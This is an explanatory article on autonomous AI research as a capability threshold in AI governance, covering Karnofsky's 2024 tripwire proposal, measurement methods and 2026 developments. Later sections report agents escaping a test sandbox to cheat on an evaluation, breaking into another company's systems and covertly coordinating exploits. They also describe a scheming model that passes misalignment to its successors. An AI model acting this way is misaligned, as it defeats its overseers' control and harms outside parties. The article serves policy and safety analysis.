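# Autonomous AI research and development as a capability threshold for governance

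## What counts as AI research and development, and how capability thresholds work

Autonomous AI research and development is the ability of AI systems to do the work of making AI more capable, with little or no human help. That work, AI research for short, includes ideas, experiments, code, data, training runs and evaluation. Several of the companies that build the most advanced models treat this ability as a capability threshold, meaning a described level of AI ability at which stated safeguards or duties apply. They do so because it could create a feedback loop, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI research and that research produces better AI.

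Such thresholds are now common in company safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve of these policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, and automated AI research is one of the three dangers that come up most often, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### The work

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next.

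A working week mixes the two. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different blend of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She reads what others have tried, plans an experiment and adapts some code to train two small models, one on each blend. A run crashes overnight, and she spends half of Tuesday finding out why. By Thursday she has scores for both models and has to decide whether the gap between them is real or noise. On Friday she writes up the result and argues for a share of the company's computing power to try the blend on a larger model, competing with colleagues who want the same chips. The week is invented, but its tasks follow *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI that groups researchers' descriptions of their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing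 results, communicating, and studying other work.

Work at an AI developer varies widely. Some employees watch large training runs and restore them when they go wrong, some keep thousands of chips working, and some keep the finished model running for the public. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty such tasks. (O\*NET is the standard American database of occupations, and Epoch AI found its entry for computer researchers far too coarse for tracking automation.) Any estimate of the percentage of "research" that AI does depends on which tasks one counts and how heavily one weights them. OpenAI, for instance, calls every member of its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

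The tasks also depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a sequence in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. As AI takes over some steps, people spend more of their effort on the ones it handles worst, and those become the bottleneck. Automating nine tenths of the tasks therefore may not bring nine tenths of the possible speed-up.

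### Four degrees of automation

Much of the disagreement over thresholds arises because people use "AI does AI research" to mean very different degrees of automation.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists | Speeds up parts of a task, for example by suggesting code or drafting a summary | Drive the work and review everything |
| AI does set tasks | Completes a piece of work that someone has specified, such as running a planned experiment | Choose the tasks, step in when the AI goes wrong, judge the results |
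| AI replaces a junior researcher | Takes a goal, finds its own method and carries the work through with the supervision a new employee would need | Set goals and priorities, decide which results to trust |
| AI replaces whole teams | Picks the problems, divides up the computing power and runs many projects that build on each other | Oversee the work, if they can keep up with it |

The evidence is strongest for set tasks. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

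The line between set tasks and the work of a junior researcher is much harder to draw. In another Anthropic experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored progress by how much of the gap between a known floor and a known ceiling was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, as a good junior researcher might, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and a research problem that comes with a reliable score is already partly a set task. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

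OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" raises the same difficulty. OpenAI defined this as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. That is more modest than the name, which suggests a replacement for a junior employee. By OpenAI's count, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

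Epoch AI offers a finer scale, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At level 2, AI "assists". At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The scale supports only limited conclusions about jobs because it rates single tasks, and a company could reach level 4 on every listed task while still having a person supervise each one.

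The amount of code written is an even weaker guide. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from that figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

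### The three parts of a threshold

Developers usually attach a threshold to an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that release or development will be delayed if they are not. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by the researcher Holden Karnofsky, works through an example about weapons. Like every other threshold, that promise needs a definition, a test and a consequence.

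The definition in this case is an AI model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky pins down the loose words with example figures. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise; a substantial chance is something above 10%. This sort of precision was rare in the early company policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points to phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a lot of room for interpretation once models become good enough for the exact line to matter. ("Tripwire" is his word for a capability threshold.)

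The ideal test would ask determined amateurs to build and release a chemical or biological weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is cheaper and far more common. The questions are informative mainly when the model does badly, because it is then unlikely to make a good weapons adviser. A model that does well may still be a poor one. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it poorly or withholding tools, and overrate it if it has memorised similar problems. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a model is close to having the ability.

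In Karnofsky's example, the developer must then meet two conditions. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice, and it may store the model only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could copy and run). Until it can meet both conditions, it should neither deploy nor store the model, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

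The format is attractive partly because people who disagree about timing can all accept it. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away expects to do little more than some testing. The weak point is enforcement, since Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also allowed that early commitments might include an escape clause if a less careful rival is close to building more capable models.

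Each part gets harder when the ability is AI research. A developer can define the threshold with a substitution condition, met when AI can do the work of human researchers at a stated cost, or an acceleration condition, met when AI progress has sped up by a stated factor. Testing is awkward because, as Karnofsky notes, many of the key tasks take months and a large computing budget. The consequence is harder to choose because the danger can arise inside the company, from work the company wants done, and blocking harmful requests from users does not address that.

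### Measuring pace and ability

An acceleration condition needs a unit of progress, usually effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer trains a model with four times the computing power of the last one, using algorithms that need only a third as much computing for the same result, effective compute has grown by 4 × 3 = 12 times. If that growth would normally take a year and AI helps achieve it in three months, progress has sped up fourfold. The unit is convenient because it combines hardware and algorithms in one number, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI objects that forecasters who extrapolate it have to guess how much effective compute would match the best human researchers.

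A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Suppose a skilled engineer needs four hours to fine-tune a small language model such as GPT-2, which means training it a little further for a particular use. If the model being tested succeeds half of the time at tasks of that length, its 50% time horizon is four hours. Anthropic puts the figure for software tasks at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of "at least" 16 hours, because it was running out of tasks long enough to measure with. Even when a model's horizon is very long, the test tasks still differ from real work. Epoch AI points out that fine-tuning GPT-2 is very different from coordinating five projects across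 a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

### Danger from the model itself

Misaligned power-seeking occurs when an AI system seeks influence, resources or freedom from oversight to pursue goals its developers did not intend. A model that does AI research would have unusual opportunities to do this, since it might write the code that monitors it or help train its successor. Karnofsky wants developers to have a strong plan for avoiding, detecting and countering this behaviour, and he describes the science behind such a plan as young.

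A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long written them. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, and a lack of evidence of danger does not suffice.

### Transformative AI and the need for a proxy

Many of the people who worry about autonomous AI research do so because it could lead to transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This definition describes the stakes clearly enough, but no developer could use it as a threshold, because the effect depends on how many firms adopt the technology, what the law allows and how much computing power there is to run it. A developer cannot observe any of this before releasing a model, and safeguards introduced only after economists could confirm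 the effect would be years late.

A developer therefore needs a proxy, meaning a narrower ability that it can examine before release and that would probably precede or help cause the wider effect. Karnofsky chose his tripwires partly this way. He left out some abilities where another would give early warning, and he used AI research as a proxy for research in many other fields. The proxy could be wrong in either direction. AI might automate most AI research and still spread slowly through the economy, or it might transform the economy while people continue to direct the research. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if models never improve beyond their mid-2026 level.

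### Late 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the work had reached "collaborates" or higher and that Claude was fully autonomous in no area the company measured. All these figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method for such counts and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. METR published an outside check in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its broadest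 conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

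## The 2024 tripwire proposal: why AI research was singled out

By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies containing capability thresholds, and sixteen companies had announced plans for similar policies. None of the published policies explained how the company chose its thresholds. Karnofsky tried to supply the missing reasoning in his Carnegie paper on tripwires that month. He called it a sketch and wanted it to provoke argument about where to set the thresholds. He proposed six tripwires, including one for AI research. Only some of his reasons for including AI research depend on a feedback loop.

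### Five criteria for a tripwire

Karnofsky looked for abilities that met five conditions:

1. There is a plausible threat. A model with the ability, widely available and without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
2. The safeguards are hard to build. If a company could remove the risk quickly and cheaply, it could wait until the risk looked plausible and would need no promise in advance.
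3. The potential damage is very high. Without safeguards there is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The ability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage condition excludes the most candidates. Karnofsky writes that, in principle, safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the lost benefits of any AI they delay. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 3% to 1%. It prevents $2 billion of expected damage, so it is worth having only if it costs less than that. These percentages are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The expected damage also depends on how society responds. An AI that excelled at fraud might fail the condition, because banks would spend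 more on detection after the first cases and could keep losses well short of a catastrophe.

To judge what might arrive soon, Karnofsky mostly imagined AI with abilities that some people already have, and asked what would happen if anyone could run many copies of such an expert. He also assumed that the AI would work through a computer, as a remote employee does. AI research fits both assumptions unusually well.

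| Tripwire | What the AI could do | Karnofsky's view of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Guide a non-expert through making and releasing one | Trillions of dollars, by comparison with COVID-19 |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Bring several modest state programmes up to the level of a top team in 2023 | Possibly far worse than a natural pandemic |
| Cyber operations | Bring a modest state programme level with the leading intelligence services | Hard to estimate, and probably a weaker case than some others |
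| Software vulnerabilities | Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable unknown flaws | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, again a weaker case |
| Persuasion | Dramatically lower the cost of changing people's views or actions | Hard to quantify |
| AI research | Automate or dramatically accelerate it | Speculative and highly debatable, though some people invoke extinction |

Karnofsky reached this list by talking to company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject experts, and by roughly estimating the damage with and without safeguards. He published his conclusions without a detailed analysis, so readers have to take the estimates partly on trust. He has declared that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. It isn't obvious how these interests would bias him, since strict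 thresholds could delay both companies' products but could also burden competitors that had no safety policy yet. His arguments for choosing AI research are easier to check than his damage estimates because he states them openly.

### Limit evals

The condition about testing led Karnofsky to propose "limit evals", the hardest evaluations of an ability that someone could in principle run and use within a year or so. For basic biological weapons, a limit eval might require the AI to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making such a weapon.

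A model that passes the hardest practical test might still lack the dangerous ability, because success in a controlled setting does not guarantee success outside it. Karnofsky argues that, since evaluators have no harder test to run, the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and put the safeguards in place.

Limit evals also help people design cheaper tests. Suppose the limit eval for AI research requires a model to carry out a six-month project and produce a useful result. Reproducing a published experiment is presumably a prerequisite, so a model that cannot do this will almost certainly fail the project, and the developer doesn't need to pay for the limit eval. Once models can reproduce experiments easily, the cheaper test no longer provides reassurance and the developer needs a harder one.

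For AI research, though, Karnofsky never describes a limit eval as concrete as the laboratory task. He suggests building tests from researchers' real duties, and points to MLE-bench, MLAgentBench and RE-Bench, three early collections of machine-learning tasks. He also suggests tracking the general performance of successive models for signs of acceleration. This second method can reveal a faster trend only after several models have contributed to it, and it does not test a model before anyone uses it.

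The shortage of hard tests had become a practical problem by early 2026. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR observed that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, scoring too high for them to rule much out. To decide whether the model could automate an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, which may be informative but falls far short of a limit eval.

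### Two ways to cross the line

AI can cross Karnofsky's AI research tripwire by meeting either of two conditions. It meets the substitution condition if it can take over the whole workload of a leading company's main capability researchers, or an equivalent amount of work, at roughly the same total cost, counting the researchers' salaries, benefits and the computing power they use. It meets the acceleration condition if it causes, "by any mechanism", a dramatic acceleration in the improvement of AI compared with 2022–2024. Karnofsky chose those years as the baseline because progress and investment were already high and good data exist.

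He needed both conditions because AI might not develop the same mixture of skills as a human researcher. A system might write and debug code brilliantly but have poor judgement about which experiments to run. People would still choose the experiments, so the system could not replace the team, but if the team made three years of progress in one year, the acceleration condition would be met. Alternatively, AI might be able to do everything the team does while a shortage of chips kept progress at its old pace. Only the substitution condition would then be met.

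The two halves also measure different things. Substitution is an ability of a model or a group of models, and a developer could conceivably test for it before release. Acceleration is a property of a whole research effort, which depends on staff, chips and management as well as on the AI. A company could cross the acceleration line with models that still need constant human direction, and this would be little evidence of what those models could do in another field.

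### A feedback loop could bring many dangers at once

Karnofsky estimated that the leading AI research teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. An AI that could do their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more, because a company can run many copies of it. Progress could then become far faster than it is now, and he expected this to cause three kinds of problems.

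AI might become vastly better than people at important tasks, including the weapons and cyber work covered by the proposal's other tripwires, before anyone has prepared. The methods for building AI might also change so quickly that models become more likely to develop dangerous goals of their own. A company or country only a few months ahead might soon have vastly more capable AI than anyone else, which could upset the balance of power and reward whoever takes the least care.

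A developer that had only just crossed the tripwire probably couldn't afford a workforce of 300,000 researcher equivalents. The substitution condition requires only that AI do the work for about the same total cost as people. If one researcher and her computing budget cost $1 million a year (a number invented for illustration), that workforce would cost $300 billion a year. A workforce that size becomes realistic if running costs then fall a long way, so the most dramatic version of the loop would come somewhat after the threshold is crossed.

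The argument also depends on extra research labour producing faster progress, and economists and forecasters disagree about how much it would. A related harm could occur even at an ordinary pace of progress, over several generations of models. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how a misaligned AI that works on its successors could pass its misalignment on to them. The scenario assumes that a highly capable AI covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and that the developer uses it for AI research without realising this.

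### The case without a feedback loop

Karnofsky expected AI to master AI research before it mastered research in general. Developers have a strong reason to train models for their own work, AI experiments give results relatively quickly, and the work needs little physical presence. A model that trains a smaller model can get results overnight, without waiting for someone to build a robot or mix a drug.

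His claim about developers' incentives has held up well. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals. The evidence from biology is mixed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts two studies. In a study of written protocols, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task.

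If Karnofsky is right about the order, a model that can do AI research is a sign that similar abilities in robotics, surveillance and other military technology may be close. He thought separate tripwires for those fields might eventually make sense. Until then, AI research could serve as a proxy for them, and he expected it to be easier to test.

Karnofsky also wanted the evaluations because they could indicate more general abilities. Research projects involve many steps, creative choices and unexpected failures, so AI systems that can complete one together probably have strong general problem-solving and coordination skills. Those skills would make them more useful to a malicious group and more dangerous if they pursued goals of their own. Karnofsky considered separate tripwires for planning, coordination and evading oversight, and noted that tests of long research projects already measure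 some of these.

Both reasons apply even if the feedback loop fails. AI might take over all the work of a leading research team while a shortage of chips holds every team to the old rate of progress. The developer would still have a system that can probably learn to do other kinds of research and can organise long, complicated projects without people. Karnofsky says that evaluations of AI research may deserve priority even for someone who assumes the loop poses no risk.

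This proxy has two limits. It depends on the substitution condition, because acceleration "by any mechanism" could come from tools with narrow abilities. Passing is also much more informative than failing, because a model that can run an entire research programme can almost certainly plan and coordinate, while one that cannot may still do both well enough to cause serious harm. For the threshold to provide warning of every danger, the ability to do AI research would have to emerge before every other dangerous capability, and Karnofsky claimed only that it would probably emerge before the ability to do other kinds of research.

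### The safeguards

Crossing this line could bring several risks at once, so Karnofsky thought developers and governments might need to prepare in advance for a wide range of them, including some that seemed far-off in 2024. He described three kinds of preparation.

The first is regulatory oversight and international coordination. A lead in AI research could reinforce itself, so companies and countries would feel extreme pressure to race. They would also compete for scarce factories and chipmaking equipment, and he thought the contest could lead to violent conflict.

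Developers would also need very strong security. A state far behind in AI could steal the weights of a model that had crossed the threshold and become competitive almost at once. It might pull ahead if it spent more on automated research or was less cautious. Karnofsky wanted security that would ideally withstand well-resourced espionage programmes, a much higher standard than stopping a terrorist group.

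The remaining safeguard is a plan for avoiding misaligned power-seeking and detecting any that occurs. Developers should have this plan by the time a dramatic acceleration becomes possible. Ideally, it would be supported by a wide consensus of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Detection matters as much as avoidance because, as Apollo Research points out, a scheming system by definition tries to hide its intentions, so a developer might use one without knowing.

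These safeguards are looser than the two conditions in Karnofsky's weapons example, which a company can clearly meet or breach. It is harder to say when international coordination is good enough, and no single company can provide it. The consensus test is also hard to apply because Karnofsky does not say who counts as an alignment researcher, how to measure agreement, or what a developer should do if the field remains split. Anthropic later required a published argument about misalignment, which a company can at least write by itself.

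### Other places to draw the line

The simplest alternative governments and companies could use is a threshold that applies once a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. The developer knows how much it will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse indicator of danger. If algorithms became three times as efficient, a developer could stay well below the threshold and still build a model as capable as one that would previously have exceeded it.

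Anthropic's recent progress illustrates the weakness of compute thresholds. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. A regulator who watched only the size of training runs would have had no reason to notice the change. Compute thresholds may still be sensible for choosing which models to examine, as long as someone then examines them.

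OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, suggests another general measure. Its thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. To continue past the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

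News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the post appeared on 30 November 2026 and built on an essay from eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki conceded that different laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its own internal code. A perplexity score also doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Someone still has to decide which score means that a model could take over a research team's work or break into a power station, and that requires the specific tests the general measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

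Separate tripwires for each domain avoid this problem. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs in place. AI adds rungs, but how much they help depends on what the attacker already has. Advice on enriching uranium is of little use to someone without centrifuges but more useful to a state with a nuclear industry. The same model can therefore be harmless in one field and dangerous in another, so a developer has to test each field. The drawback is that the list of tests is long and covers only the dangers someone has thought of. Karnofsky's scheme is a compromise, with separate tripwires for weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion, and a single tripwire for AI research that serves as a proxy for other research.

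Another option is to test directly for transformative AI by estimating, before release, how much of the economy's work a model could do. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an older study, measures general ability in roughly this way, by the share of cognitive tasks AI can readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2022. This would capture broad ability better than a test of AI research does, but it would require credible tests for many occupations. It would also give little weight to AI research, the job that worries Karnofsky most. The few hundred researchers at each leading company earn a tiny part of all wages, so AI could replace all of them and barely change the score.

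### The proxy and the events of 2026

Cyber abilities reached a company's highest danger level before AI research abilities did. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

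By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In July, during an internal cyber evaluation, they escaped their isolated test environment and went after information that would help them cheat on the test. According to CSIS, OpenAI had missed a warning some weeks earlier, when models training on tasks that were accidentally impossible used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days.

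In their published assessments, the companies remained much less alarmed about AI research. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also dated 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It left the risk from automated AI research at "low" and judged the model well below its human researchers. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. As of early October, no leading developer was known to have declared an AI research threshold crossed.

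This sequence shows that an AI research threshold cannot be the only alarm, since anyone relying on it alone would have had no warning while agents attacked real systems. Karnofsky did not propose using it alone, and his separate tripwire for software vulnerabilities describes something close to what OpenAI found in Astra. Cyber abilities also developed early for much the same reasons he gave for AI research. CSIS attributes their speed to the work being done entirely on computers and to training that favours easily checked skills such as coding. Karnofsky was largely right about which conditions would favour rapid progress, though more than one dangerous field met those conditions.

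The breaches are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI research ability indicates general problem-solving and coordination. The agents worked together, dealt with obstacles and carried out a long operation that nobody had assigned them. Karnofsky hoped research evaluations would reveal these abilities, but they appeared while developers still judged their models far from replacing researchers. But the substitution condition is a very high bar, since it requires AI to do everything a top team does. Scores on long research tasks below that bar might have given a better warning, so the breaches are stronger evidence against waiting for the threshold than against testing for AI research ability at all.

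They provide very little evidence about whether AI research will be automated before other research. Breaking into a computer system is different from designing robots or weapons. In biology, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help with known weapons but could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones, so neither kind of researcher had a substitute yet. Mathematics may be a counterexample. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions that AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. But solving a famous problem is much easier than replacing a mathematics department, and mathematics is quick, screen-based work, as AI research is.

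A model may also cross a threshold before its developer announces it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, the AI research threshold was crossed before OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the cyber threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that, by the autumn, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

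On 10 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own AI research threshold. The disclosure appeared in an amended prospectus for its upcoming public share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI co-author, quotes the filing. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A company seeking investors has an incentive to sound as if it is accelerating, but a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

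The November declaration concerned acceleration. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff at a competitive cost, so the substitution condition remained unmet. Karnofsky's proxy, the claim that automated AI research would signal wide research ability, depends on that condition. The declaration is therefore evidence about the feedback loop, but the proxy has not yet been properly tested.

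The two companies also gave different reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's cyber abilities. Anthropic's threshold could no longer force a pause by itself, because in February the company had dropped its pledge to stop training at a fixed line, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. On 30 November, its chief executive set out voluntary measures and proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check either measure, and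 that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

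## Whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress

The most alarming reason for setting a threshold at AI research is that automating it would make AI improve much faster. For that to happen, AI has to raise the output of the whole research effort, including the parts AI does badly. The resulting better models then have to raise output again, by enough to keep the process going. A company might get the first gain without the second. In that case, it would have one burst of progress and then return to roughly its old pace.

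### Faster coding and the rest of the job

Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours of other work and 5 hours of coding. Her output rises by a factor of 100/55, or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 50 hours, so faster coding can at most double her output. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

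The maximum speedup depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI does 90% of it instantly, output can rise up to tenfold, and at 99% it can rise up to a hundredfold. A company could therefore automate most of its research and speed up only modestly, then speed up much more as AI takes over the last few tasks.

The calculation assumes that researchers will keep doing the same mixture of work, which they probably won't. When code takes little time to write, a researcher might try five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best, and speed up her work by more than 1.8 times if she has the chips to run all five. But the calculation also leaves out the time she must spend checking code she didn't write.

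Evidence from ordinary software development shows a similar gap between code and output. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This is only indirect evidence about AI companies, because an improvement to training code is useful if it saves computing power, even if it is never released. Still, it is a reason to distrust any estimate of research progress based on lines of code.

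Surveys report moderate productivity gains from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers claimed a gain of about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a METR trial with early-2025 tools found that AI had made experienced programmers less productive. The gains are clearly trending upwards, but their size is hard to interpret.

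The technology itself can also create bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system whose efficiency depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI is good at improving. Suppose each accounts for half of the computing cost. If AI reduces the cost of the first to zero, the total halves and can't fall further until someone improves the second. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Progress will probably jump while AI works through the problems that suit it, then slow.

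In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think agents can already contribute to leading research on their own but take only the low-hanging fruit. A METR test based on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives this view some support. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spent 16 hours of work on each 1% of speed-up, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily, with a computing budget of up to $10,000. AI agents had so far made only small contributions. This was a hard starting point because the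 easy gains were gone, but companies have also spent years working on their own training code.

### Returns to research

Under full automation, tasks done by humans would no longer limit the pace of AI research. Whether progress then speeds up depends on whether better software adds enough AI researchers to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

Economists study this question using a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a company can get from a fixed set of chips, so when it doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers without buying more chips.

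Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the previous one, because the total to be matched is twice as large. If *r* is 1, software efficiency and the workforce also double, so the next doubling takes the same time and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is 2, the workforce quadruples while the work only doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.4, so the next doubling takes longer. The table extends this calculation, assuming that chips stay fixed and the first doubling takes a year.

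| *r* | Gain in software efficiency per doubling of effort | Months taken by the first four doublings of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

If *r* is 0.5, the software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. Economists describe such a loop as fizzling out. Nor can *r* stay above 1 forever, because software eventually reaches physical limits.

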